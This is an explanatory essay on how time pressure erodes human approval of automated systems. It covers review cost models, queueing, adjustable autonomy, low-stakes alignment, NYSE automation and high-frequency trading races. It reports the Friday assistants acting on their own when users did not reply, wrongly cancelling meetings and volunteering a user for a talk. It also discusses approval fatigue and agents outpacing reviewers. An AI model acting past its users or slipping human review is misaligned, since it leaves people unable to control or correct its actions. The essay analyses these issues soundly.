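# Speed and latency pressure toward fully autonomous execution

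## What waiting for human approval costs

Human approval is a common safeguard on automatic systems. Before software moves money, disconnects a computer from a network or sends a driverless car across a junction, it can stop and ask a person, who may notice a mistake the software missed. The delay often hardly matters, but some actions lose value with every second they wait, because a share price moves or an intruder reaches another machine. In such work, anyone who removes the approval step gains an advantage. Stock trading has the longest record of this incentive. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks of many steps with little direction, now create the same incentive in customer service and programming.

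A system's *latency* is the time between an event or request and the action that answers it. A person can oversee that action in several ways. At an *approval gate*, the system must stop until a person approves the action. A *veto window* gives a person a fixed time to stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. In *after-the-fact review*, a person checks actions after the system has carried them out. All three appear in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-level scale of automation, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. If the person doesn't respond, because they are asleep for example, the system waits at level 5 but acts at level 6.

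Developers of AI agents use much the same arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes agents that pause before each consequential action, agents that act and then show their results, and agents that run freely until a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, makes them stop and ask. Operators can choose a different arrangement for each task or tool, so removing an approval step may take only a change of settings. Checking afterwards can replace prior approval only where somebody can still undo the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after an irreversible step is only notifying people, who can no longer control what it did.

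A second vocabulary comes largely from the debate over weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on the US Department of Defense, gives the usual definitions: a human *in the loop* takes a direct part in the process, a human *on the loop* oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a human *out of the loop* is absent from it. In terms of approval, the person approves each action, watches and can intervene, or does neither. The labels are only useful if it is clear which process they describe. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies the target and decides to fire, then the missile finds the target again with its own radar and steers itself there. A human is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the guidance. Similarly, a manager who approves a trading program does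 not approve the individual orders it sends.

### What sets the clock

Four kinds of pressure put a price on the wait, and the price rises differently under each.

While a firm waits for human approval, a rival may act first. In a *latency race*, several firms react to the same event and only the first to arrive profits, so a firm that arrives after a competitor has taken the trade gets nothing, whether it is a millisecond or an hour late. The loss also depends on how long the other firms wait. If every firm waited equally long for human approval, none would lose the race by waiting.

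An intruder in a computer network can break into more machines in the minutes it takes an analyst to read an alert. The damage grows the longer the response waits for approval, and the intruder can choose an hour when nobody is there to read the alert.

Some physical processes leave no time for a person to intervene. Shneiderman's examples are airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. People then have to apply their judgement earlier, through careful design and long testing, and later, by monitoring the devices in use. Other machines have an acceptable way to wait. A car, for example, can often pull over, though this inconveniences the passengers and the traffic behind.

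A customer on hold may leave, and each extra minute makes that more likely. A company can choose to accept this risk and give a slower but better answer.

Plenty of automated work faces these pressures only weakly or not at all. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey and interview study of deployed AI agents, found that 66% of them could take minutes or longer to respond, and that 17% had no explicit limit. Only 5 of the 20 interview cases needed real-time responses, including voice agents. Most of the others did background work that would otherwise wait for a busy employee, and practitioners said that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than the human baseline. These findings are good evidence that the pressure for near-zero latency is not universal, but weaker evidence that people will keep human approval steps, because a user who tolerates a program that takes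 five minutes may not tolerate an approver who checks requests twice a day.

### When a review is worth the wait

Whether a gate pays for itself comes down to one comparison. Review pays when

**error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > delay cost + reviewer's cost**

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents per action, and the right side is the loss that the review itself causes on every action, including correct ones.

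This example uses invented numbers and ignores the reviewer's cost. Suppose an action is worth $100 if the system takes it immediately, and its value halves every 10 minutes. Suppose also that 2% of actions are wrong, each wrong action costs $500, and reviewers catch 80% of them. Review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 per action, but a 5-minute wait reduces the action's value from $100 to about $71, a loss of $29. Review breaks even only if the reviewer answers within about 1.2 minutes.

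If a wrong action costs $5,000 and everything else stays the same, review is worth $80 per action. That makes the 5-minute wait well worth it, and even a wait of up to about 23 minutes would be justified. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on what an error costs, and also on who bears that cost. If the firm pays only $500 of the $5,000, it saves money by removing review, even though keeping it is better once the costs to everyone affected are counted. The firm will also probably know its delay cost better than its error cost, since it sees the delay on every action and an error on only one in fifty.

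The rule treats each action alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead models what share of its actions an agent should take without review when errors can spread from one unreviewed action to the next. If a is the unreviewed share, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β how strongly errors propagate, the cost per action is (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa). If errors do not spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, a mixture can be best, with a = (c − h)/(2βh). For an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, the cost is lowest when 78% of actions go unreviewed.

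That optimum is sensitive to delay, which the model leaves out. Adding just under 20% to the cost of a review to account for delay, with the other numbers unchanged, is enough to raise the best unreviewed share to 100%.

### Why the queue is worse than the review

The illustration took the wait as given, but in practice it rises steeply with the number of other requests the reviewer has. The simplest queue model assumes one reviewer, requests that arrive at random and reviews of randomly varying length. In that model, if the reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour, the mean time from request to decision is 1 / (60 − arrivals per hour) hours.

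| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision | Value left in the $100 action after that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1.2 minutes | $92 |
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | $87 |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | $66 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | $25 |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | $2 |

Going from 50 requests an hour to 57 adds 14% to the work and more than triples the wait. Requests come in clumps, and a reviewer with little spare time cannot clear one clump before the next arrives. At 60 an hour the queue grows without limit. An employer who wants to keep the approval gate in the $500 case and hold the mean time to 1.2 minutes, as in the top row, has to pay a reviewer who sits idle for 50 minutes of every hour.

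Waits can be longer than the model predicts because a single event may trigger many requests at once, as when a blackout in San Francisco created a backlog of requests for human confirmation from Waymo's driverless taxis. Irregular review times also lengthen waits. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the wait depends on how variable the work is as well as how much there is. In one of its calculations, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, but tasks waited longer than before at low and moderate loads because a few errors passed review and later needed long repairs.

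Congestion also changes which drafts the reviewer reads. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer reads a draft only if the apparent chance of an error exceeds θ/(κK), where K is the loss from an error that escapes, κ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk, and θ is the value of the reviewer's time, which rises with the queue. When they made risky drafts more common, θ rose and the threshold went from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of containing an error now passed unread. The calculation uses chosen parameters and assumes a perfectly rational reviewer, leaving out fatigue and boredom.

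In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review the evidence on "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. They also note that agents generate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. As the load rises, delays grow and reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, so human approval is less likely to meet the break-even rule. The approval requirement can still stay in a firm's policy for a long time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore treats human approval as a claim that a firm has to support with data such as approval times and rejection rates, on the grounds that pro forma approvals leave the agent more autonomous than the policy states.

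To avoid overloading reviewers, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum number of reviews per person. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The first two options delay work, and the third adds wages. The framework also allows automated rules to handle low-risk, reversible actions. This reduces both delay and wages, so a firm in a hurry has a reason to classify more and more of its actions as low-risk and reversible.

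### Handing a decision over and taking it back

In the cases so far, the software has either asked for approval or acted on its own. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked out what happens if it can switch between the two. *Adjustable autonomy* means a system varies how much it decides for itself, passing a decision to a person and sometimes taking it back.

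Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute encountered this problem in their own office, where each member of a research group had a software assistant called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers. Friday often could not determine where its user was or what the user intended, and the user, who knew, did not always answer.

The first version of Friday learned from examples when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a time-out so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without a reply. This helped at first, but the agents made mistakes once the system was in use around the clock. One wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's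 weekly research meeting when the time-out forced a choice. One postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and one volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

Users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box on their workstation, an hour to answer a message on a handheld computer, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, as Scerri and colleagues model it, a five-minute limit would expire before the user answers 37% of the time at the workstation and 92% of the time on the handheld. Most handheld decisions would then be made by time-out, even if the time-out was meant only as a backstop.

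Their replacement plans the whole sequence in advance. Let q(t) be the expected quality of the person's decision at time t, s(t) the quality of the software's own decision, p(t) the chance of a reply at that moment, and w(t) the cost of having waited so long. The expected value of asking and then taking over at time T is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) [q(t) − w(t)] dt + (chance of no reply by T) × [s(T) − w(T)]

The software should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the gap in quality between the person's decision and its own. If the rate of loss does not increase and the chance of a reply stays constant, software that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely, because its situation never gets worse than it was at the start. A time-out makes sense when the rate of loss increases, as it does while a room fills with people. In the $100 example, the value falls fastest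 in the first minutes, so if the software is going to act without approval, it should do so before asking.

The software can also postpone a meeting by, say, 15 minutes, which is disruptive but gives the user more time to reply. This helps most when a reply is moderately likely, because the extra minutes make little difference with people who almost never answer or who answer quickly anyway. The new Friday could postpone a meeting at most three times, and users could forbid particular actions. Over seven months in 2000, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users they made at least half of the postponements on their own. Scerri and colleagues judged the decisions consistently sensible, but they were evaluating their own system in one research group, where a mistake mostly wasted colleagues' time.

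How widely this applies depends on what sets the deadline. A meeting can start late and a car may be able to stop, but a trading firm can't ask a rival to wait 15 minutes. The model also assumes that users who respond are always right, so it accounts for delay but not for users who approve an action without paying attention.

In later work, *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) keep that assumption but model several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. The model has separate costs for delay, for interrupting the person and for the time an answer takes. An agent can work on other parts of its task while its question waits, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. An agent with other work to do may therefore do better by asking early. In 864 simulated cases, coordinating questions across agents cut total cost by 18% to 31% on average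 compared with three standard rules for when to ask. Part of the delay cost therefore comes from agents sitting idle, and better scheduling can recover that part without removing the person. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that similar rules could govern today's agents, provided they also account for whether an action is reversible and whether a person is available to ask.

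### Low stakes and the time to stop

A firm that removes human approval is betting that it can correct mistakes afterwards. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's post *low stakes alignment* describes when that bet is safe. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. In a *low-stakes setting*, any small set of decisions matters little, so only average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but retraining fixes it before anything irreversible happens. The remaining problem is finding a good objective to train on. The high-stakes part of alignment, which Christiano calls handling catastrophes, covers failures that are over before anyone can retrain.

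In the formal version, ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome. The latency, which Christiano calls k, is the number of decisions between the latest data used in training and the decision that the retrained system makes. Their product, ρk, is the total damage the system can do before retraining, and the setting counts as low-stakes when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If a system acts a thousand times faster but retraining takes the same number of hours, k is a thousand times larger.

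Christiano was writing about training, but the same product applies to any automatic system that somebody may have to halt:

**harm before correction ≈ rate of loss × time to stop**

*Time to stop* is the time from the first wrong action until the system halts. Suppose 2% of actions are wrong and each wrong one costs $5. At one action a minute, the system loses $6 an hour, so stopping it is not urgent. At a thousand actions a second, it loses $360,000 an hour, even though each action is still low-stakes on its own. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012.

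Stopping a system also takes time, because someone has to notice the harmful pattern, believe it is real and find the switch. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewing aggregate patterns is too coarse to prevent harms whose pattern becomes clear only afterwards, while intervening in every action defeats the purpose of having an agent. Christiano worries about a slower version of this problem, in which a situation deteriorates through many small changes that people cannot understand one by one. In both cases, a person who was too slow to approve the actions may well be too slow to stop them, unless the stopping is automatic.

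## How stock exchanges replaced human traders with automatic execution

For most of the twentieth century, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a *specialist*, a dealer who ran trading in it from a fixed post on the exchange floor and was expected to keep the market orderly by trading with their firm's own money when buyers and sellers did not match. *Floor brokers* walked between the posts carrying out orders for clients such as pension funds. The specialist executed each trade by hand (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*), so every order went through a person who acted as something close to an approval gate.

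The specialist decided what prices to quote, whether to fill an order personally or wait for another buyer, and how far to let the price move. The broker decided when to trade and how much of a client's order to reveal. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) gives the example of a fund that wanted 30,000 shares of IBM. If the whole order became known, the price would rise before the fund had finished buying, so the fund hired a broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a little at a time.

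Both also had to judge the people they dealt with. A dealer who sells to someone with better information tends to lose money, which is called *adverse selection*. Dealers protect themselves by widening the *spread*, the gap between their buying and selling prices, which costs every customer money. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) draws on earlier fieldwork to describe other defences used on trading floors. A broker could hint at who was selling, which reassured buyers that the seller had no special knowledge, and traders shunned colleagues who behaved badly.

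The same discretion allowed abuse, and in the 1920s some specialists helped manipulate the stocks they were responsible for. Even honest floor traders had an advantage, because they could look at an outsider's order before deciding whether to trade against it. Investors away from the floor therefore had reasons besides speed to want to bypass it.

### Ways around the floor

Jerome Pustilnik and Herbert Behrens founded Instinet in 1969. Its terminals let large institutions trade with each other without a specialist in between, though the company stayed small for more than a decade.

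The NYSE first automated the delivery of orders, while human specialists still executed the trades. Its DOT system, introduced in 1976, sent orders for 100 shares electronically to the specialist's post. Its successor, SuperDOT, introduced in 1984, accepted larger orders and *limit orders*, which set the worst price the customer will accept. Orders sent electronically did not need a floor broker, and floor traders' share of NYSE volume fell from 70% in 1990–91 to 55% in 1997 and about half by 1999, according to figures collected by Hendershott and Moulton.

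Trading changed faster in stocks listed on Nasdaq, which had dealers but no floor. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted rules that made dealers show customers' limit orders to the public. *Electronic communications networks* such as Island and Archipelago, which matched buyers and sellers by computer, could now compete with the dealers on price. Trading soon became highly automated in Nasdaq stocks, but not in NYSE stocks. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that the NYSE still handled 79.1% of the volume in its own listings in January 2005.

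A European exchange had already lost far more of its trading in one product, and far faster. Futures on German government bonds, known as Bund futures, traded both in London, where members of the LIFFE exchange shouted orders in a pit, and in Frankfurt, where the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) was entirely electronic. London had most of the trading at the start of 1997. By the end of 1998 almost all of it was in Frankfurt, and LIFFE was moving its own contracts to screens.

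DTB had advantages besides automation. It cut its fees, and European rules in force since 1996 let it put terminals in other countries, including on desks in London. Traders also prefer to trade where others do, because it is easier to buy and sell there. Once enough of them had switched, the rest had little reason to stay, so the slower exchange lost nearly all trading in the contract, not just the customers who cared about speed.

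### Regulation NMS

New York's floor had some protection from this kind of collapse. The US exchanges had agreed in the 1970s that a market should avoid a *trade-through*, a trade at a worse price than another market was displaying. The rules treated a price that a computer would honour at once the same as one that a specialist had to confirm. If the NYSE showed the best price, a broker had to send the order there and wait for the specialist.

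The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (National Market System, 2005) gives the usual wait for an order as about 1 second at an automated market and 15 seconds at a manual one. While an order waited at the NYSE, the price there could disappear, and so could the slightly worse price that an automated market elsewhere would have honoured immediately. The old rules forced fast markets to wait for slow ones, so the NYSE lost less business because of the specialist's delay than it otherwise would have.

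Regulation NMS kept the ban on trade-throughs, made it stricter and extended it to Nasdaq stocks. But its order protection rule, Rule 611, protects a quote only if anyone can trade against it immediately and automatically. The exchange's system must fill an incoming order up to the full size of the quote and cancel any remainder if the sender requests it. It must then report the result to the sender and update the quote, with "no human discretion" after the order arrives. The SEC set no fixed time limit because it expected any number to become obsolete, but it said other markets could reasonably bypass an exchange that repeatedly took more than one second to respond.

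A specialist could still quote prices by hand, but the rest of the market could now ignore those quotes. The SEC wanted investors to get the best displayed price, and its staff had estimated that about 1 trade in 40 took place at a worse one. Although the SEC did not present the rule as a plan to remove people, Hendershott and Moulton concluded that it made traditional floor trading effectively impossible, because people are too slow to comply.

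### The Hybrid Market

The large exchanges responded partly by buying their electronic rivals. In April 2005 the NYSE bid for Archipelago, and Nasdaq then agreed to buy Instinet. Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC* reports that the new rule was one of the reasons given for the deals. By September 2009 Archipelago, renamed NYSE Arca, handled 13.2% of US share trading, almost as much as the 14.7% on the NYSE itself.

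The NYSE introduced what it called the Hybrid Market on its own floor. It had offered automatic execution since 2000, but only for limit orders of up to 1,099 shares, and each customer had to wait 30 seconds before using it again. Between October 2006 and January 2007, it raised the limit to a million shares, dropped the waiting period, and included *market orders*, which trade at whatever price is available. Automatic execution became the default. Specialists could still take part, but they increasingly did so through their own algorithms.

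The design gave each stock a price range, whose edges the NYSE called *liquidity replenishment points*. Inside the range, orders executed automatically. If the price moved quickly to an edge, automatic execution switched off and the stock went back to an auction, where the specialist and brokers could look for the other side of the trade and agree on a price before automatic execution resumed. This was a kind of *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts trading or another automatic process when a set limit is crossed, but it slowed trading in a single stock, whereas a market-wide halt stops trading in all of them.

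Hendershott and Moulton report that stocks were in automatic mode 98.9% of the time just after the launch, which left about four minutes of an average trading day for the auction. The NYSE loosened the limits further in February 2007.

When the NYSE slowed trading in a stock to hold an auction, its quotes for that stock counted as manual under the new rules and lost their protection, so trading could continue elsewhere at prices that traders on the floor had not agreed to. Specialists also could not decide for themselves when a situation needed human attention. Investment funds had worried that an exchange would switch to manual trading whenever that suited its members, so the SEC required the conditions for switching to be specific and set in advance.

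The change in NYSE-listed stocks over these years was enormous. The SEC compared 2005 with 2009:

| NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order at the quoted price | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

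The NYSE became about fourteen times faster but still lost most of its market share. Beunza and Millo, who studied the exchange from 2003 to 2012, call its 2006 design largely unsuccessful. A redesign in 2008 kept manual trading for crises and for the opening and close of the day, and the exchange's share then stabilised. They argue that the floor also made the market more resilient. After the crash of May 2010, exchanges without floors had to cancel more than 15,000 trades, while the NYSE cancelled none. However, the NYSE's price limits were also slowing trading during the crash, so it is hard to know how much the people on the floor helped.

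### What automation did to prices

Three studies give different answers on whether automatic execution gave investors a better deal. Part of the reason may be that each looks at the removal of a different human task.

Until 2003, NYSE specialists published the best available prices by hand. The exchange then introduced software that issued a new quote whenever the list of waiting orders changed, starting with some stocks before others. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used this staggered start to separate the effect of trading algorithms from other changes in the market. Their full sample covers 943 stocks from 2001 to 2005. They could not see which orders came from algorithms, so they estimated algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume.

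Spreads on large stocks narrowed, mainly because adverse selection fell. Faster quotes gave algorithms faster feedback, which probably helped them withdraw outdated prices before other traders could exploit them. The study found no significant effect for smaller stocks, though its test was weaker there. Surprisingly, the traders who supplied the quotes also earned more. The suggested explanation is that good algorithms took time to build, so the first firms to have them faced little competition.

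The Hybrid Market instead widened spreads. Hendershott and Moulton matched 500 NYSE stocks with 500 Nasdaq stocks of similar size and price, and compared the 20 trading days before each NYSE stock changed over with the 20 days after. Floor traders' share of volume fell from about 15% to 11%. Relative to the Nasdaq stocks, spreads rose by 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for all but the smallest companies, an increase of almost 10%. For somebody who buys $10,000 of shares and later sells them, that is about 53 cents, which adds up to a large amount across a whole market.

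Floor traders' informal protection against adverse selection also seems to have weakened. Before the change, trades between people on the floor involved less adverse selection than purely electronic trades. Afterwards they involved more, and Hendershott and Moulton take this as a sign that cooperation on the floor had broken down.

The evidence on whether prices became more accurate is less settled. The 2007 draft found no change in efficiency. The published version, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011), found that prices contained less noise and so became more efficient. It also gives the clearest measure of the gain in speed, with execution time for market orders falling from 10 seconds to less than one. Both versions found wider spreads, so that result looks more robust than the one about efficiency. Whether faster execution was worth the wider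 spreads depends on the investor. A fund running a strategy across dozens of stocks may gladly pay a slightly wider spread for speed, but a person buying shares for retirement gains very little from saving nine seconds.

The two episodes may have had different results because they removed different kinds of work. Typing in quotes was mostly clerical, and software did it better, but choosing when and with whom to trade used information that the software did not have. This is only an interpretation, since the changes came almost four years apart and the studies used different methods.

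The pandemic then led the NYSE to close its floor for two months from 23 March 2020 and go fully electronic. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks that had never depended on a floor, before and after the closure. Spreads widened without the floor traders, and pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, according to *Not so fast, robots* (2023), published by the University at Buffalo, where Roesch works. The floor reopened in two stages under different conditions, which helped the researchers investigate the cause. They concluded that people meeting in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

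March 2020 was an unusual month, and the study's comparison group controls for shocks that hit all stocks alike but not for any that hit NYSE companies harder. The closure also left some human judgement in place. *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) explains that designated market makers, the specialists' successors, kept working remotely, while floor brokers could not trade at all. The study therefore measures the value of floor brokers and of being in the same room more than the value of human oversight in general.

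Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found contrary evidence from the same closure in the closing auction, which sets each stock's official price at 4:00pm. Most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50pm, but floor brokers could add or change orders until seconds before the end. While the floor was shut, the auction became more predictable. At 3:55pm, 84% of the eventual volume was already matched, up from 56%, and the gap between the forecast price and the final price shrank by about 31%. Both improvements disappeared when the floor reopened on 26 May.

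The two results are compatible for most of the day, and Hu and Murphy accept that floor trading may have some value then. The results are harder to reconcile at the close. An earlier version of the Brogaard paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found that the floor's benefits were strongest around the opening and closing auctions. The papers use different measures of quality, and a broker who gets a good price for a client's late order can make the auction less predictable for everyone else.

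### Cost, speed or regulation

Cost probably explains most of the floor's early decline. A program could split up an order like the one for IBM more cheaply than a broker could, and the number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred over several decades. By June 2006, before the Hybrid Market switched over its first stock, floor traders already handled only slightly more than 20% of NYSE volume. The growing number of trades also favored automation. The 22.1 million trades a day in 2009 work out to more than 900 a second, too many for people to execute by hand. But automation also created many of those trades by cutting large orders into small pieces.

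Speed mattered as well. Hendershott and Moulton cite research showing that markets attract more orders when their reported execution times improve. But speed does not explain the timing. The NYSE faced much faster rivals for most of a decade and still had 79.1% of the volume in the stocks it listed in early 2005.

The old trade-through rules protected slow exchanges, and Regulation NMS ended that protection. The NYSE gave the regulation as one of its three reasons for the Hybrid Market, alongside customer choice and rising volume, and the SEC later called it an important impetus for the change. The SEC was reacting to automated markets that already existed, so the rule can't be the original cause. But it seems to have determined when the specialist's manual step disappeared from ordinary trades, and it removed much of what had let the NYSE keep that step without losing customers. The Bund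 contest suggests that the floor would have struggled eventually anyway, though even there the electronic exchange needed permission to put its terminals in other countries.

The United States may soon get a partial test of this. SEC commissioners Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins dissented from Regulation NMS in 2005. Atkins was SEC chairman by 2025, and in June 2026 the agency proposed to repeal the regulation's Rule 611. The agency argues in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) that the rule has added cost and complexity and that today's fast, connected markets no longer need it. Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities objects that repeal could hurt retail investors, and that the proposal set no date for a final vote.

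Repeal would end the legal disadvantage of manual quotes, since no quote would be protected. If floors still don't return for ordinary trading, as seems likely, then cost and speed are enough to keep human traders out now, whatever removed them originally.

### Who still trades on the floor

The University at Buffalo counted 13 registered US stock exchanges in 2023, of which only the NYSE still had human floor traders. Its market makers step in at the opening, at the close and when orders become badly unbalanced. Its brokers matter most at the end of the day. Hu and Murphy, using the exchange's own 2019 figure, report that floor brokers entered 35% of closing-auction orders by hand. Outside the stock market, the options exchange Cboe opened a new Chicago trading floor in 2022, where brokers negotiate large orders with several parts.

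Speed matters less in a closing auction than in continuous trading, where the first order to reach a good price gets it. The auction collects orders for hours beforehand and executes them together at one price, so arriving a millisecond earlier gains almost nothing and a person has time to think. Large, awkward orders also benefit most from discretion during these auctions, which is the reason the exchange and its brokers give for keeping the floor.

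Floor brokers also have privileges that electronic traders lack. The journal version of *Vestigial Tails?* finds that closing prices are more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, and describes a trade-off between letting some traders act late and getting an accurate price. The NYSE has a financial interest in allowing late orders. Hu and Murphy estimate that the higher fees on floor brokers' late orders brought it an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018.

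## Why trading firms race in millionths of a second

Once exchanges executed orders automatically, as the NYSE did with its Hybrid Market, most of the remaining delay came from traders' own computers and the cables between them. *High-frequency trading* firms, which use very fast computers to send and cancel huge numbers of orders, began competing to shorten those delays. They measured the differences in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) around 2010, and in microseconds (millionths) or sometimes billionths of a second a decade later. Firms pay for such small advantages because of a trade called *latency arbitrage*.

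### How a race unfolds

Futures on the S&P 500 stock index trade in Chicago, while a fund that holds the same 500 stocks trades on exchanges near New York. Their prices should move together. Suppose a trading firm is offering to sell shares of the fund at $100.01 when the futures price jumps, making each share worth $100.06. The firm's offer is now *stale*, and anyone who buys at $100.01 can expect to sell about 5 cents higher.

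The firm sees the jump and sends a message to cancel its offer. Rivals see the same jump and send orders to buy at the old price, which traders call *sniping*. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the cancellation arrives first, the firm loses nothing. If a rival's order arrives first, that rival gains 5 cents a share at the firm's expense, and the other rivals get nothing.

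The firms in this race all have the same information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchange, which treats time as continuous and handles orders one by one. Even if every firm sees a price jump at the same instant and has identical equipment, the exchange still has to process one message first. With five equally fast firms, one tries to cancel its outdated offer while the other four try to trade against it, so the firm that made the offer loses the race 80% of the time.

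### Who pays for sniping

In the model of Budish and colleagues, investors arrive at random to buy or sell one share each, and N equally fast trading firms serve them. Everyone can see the share's true value, which occasionally jumps. One firm posts prices and the others wait to snipe. Let λ be the number of investors per minute, μ the number of jumps per minute, J the size of a jump, and s the spread.

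The firm that posts prices earns half the spread, s/2, from each investor. A sniper gains J − s/2 from any jump larger than s/2. The total value of sniping per minute is therefore

L = μ × Pr(J > s/2) × E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

where Pr is a probability and E an average. The firm posting prices loses the race (N − 1)/N of the time, so it earns λs/2 − L(N − 1)/N. Each sniper wins 1/N of the time and earns L/N. Since any firm can choose either role, both must pay equally well, and N drops out:

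**λ × s/2 = L**

In this model, investors pay through the spread what sniping is worth. If ten investors arrive per minute and the value jumps by 11 cents once a minute, the spread settles at 2 cents. The firm posting prices collects half the spread, 1 cent, from each investor, for a total of 10 cents a minute. The jump is worth 11 − 1 = 10 cents to whoever wins the race. Without sniping, competition would push the model's spread to zero. Real spreads also have to cover losses to traders with private information, which the model leaves out to isolate the effect of the race.

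A second condition is that firms keep entering until N × c = λ × s/2, where c is what each firm spends per minute to be fast. In the example, five firms would each spend 2 cents a minute on cables and computers, using up the entire 10 cents, and investors end up bearing that cost.

### Why every firm buys speed

Suppose two firms compete for races worth $10 million a year, and faster equipment costs $3 million a year. Equally fast firms split the prize, and otherwise the faster one takes it all. The table shows what one firm earns:

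| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays slow** | $5 million | $0 |
| **Firm buys speed** | $7 million | $2 million |

Each firm earns $2 million more by buying speed, whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy it and earn $2 million each, although they would earn $5 million each if neither did. For the same reason, a firm would earn less if it added a one-second human check and its rival did not.

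If trading firms agreed to stop competing on speed, they would save money, but investors would gain little. In the model, equally slow firms still snipe each other's outdated quotes, so the bid-ask spread stays the same.

In 2010 Spread Networks invested $300 million in a straighter fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish (2023) notes in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* that the cable was soon obsolete. Firms have since paid for microwave links, chips with trading rules built in, and space next to exchanges or even on their roofs.

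Budish and colleagues examined whether this competition was reducing profits. They compared prices of the S&P 500 future and the matching fund from 2005 to 2011. The two prices look almost identical on a chart covering an hour, but gaps between them are visible on a chart covering a quarter of a second. The median opportunity to profit from a gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. Firms had to be faster to capture each opportunity, but the profit per opportunity stayed roughly constant. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year, and there are hundreds of similar pairs.

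### Counting the losers

Adding up known pairs can't give a total for the whole market, because nobody has a complete list. Ordinary market data don't help much either, because they record every trade and every order waiting on the exchange, but not orders that arrive too late to have any effect.

The exchange does, however, send an error message to the loser of a race. A sniper who arrives too late is told that the order has expired, and a firm that fails to withdraw its quote in time is told that it was too late to cancel. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used these messages to find the races. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain the data from the London Stock Exchange. The data included about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, for the large companies in the FTSE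 350 index.

A race required at least two participants to go after the same stock at the same price, with at least one succeeding and one failing. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first, a window that averaged about 200 microseconds.

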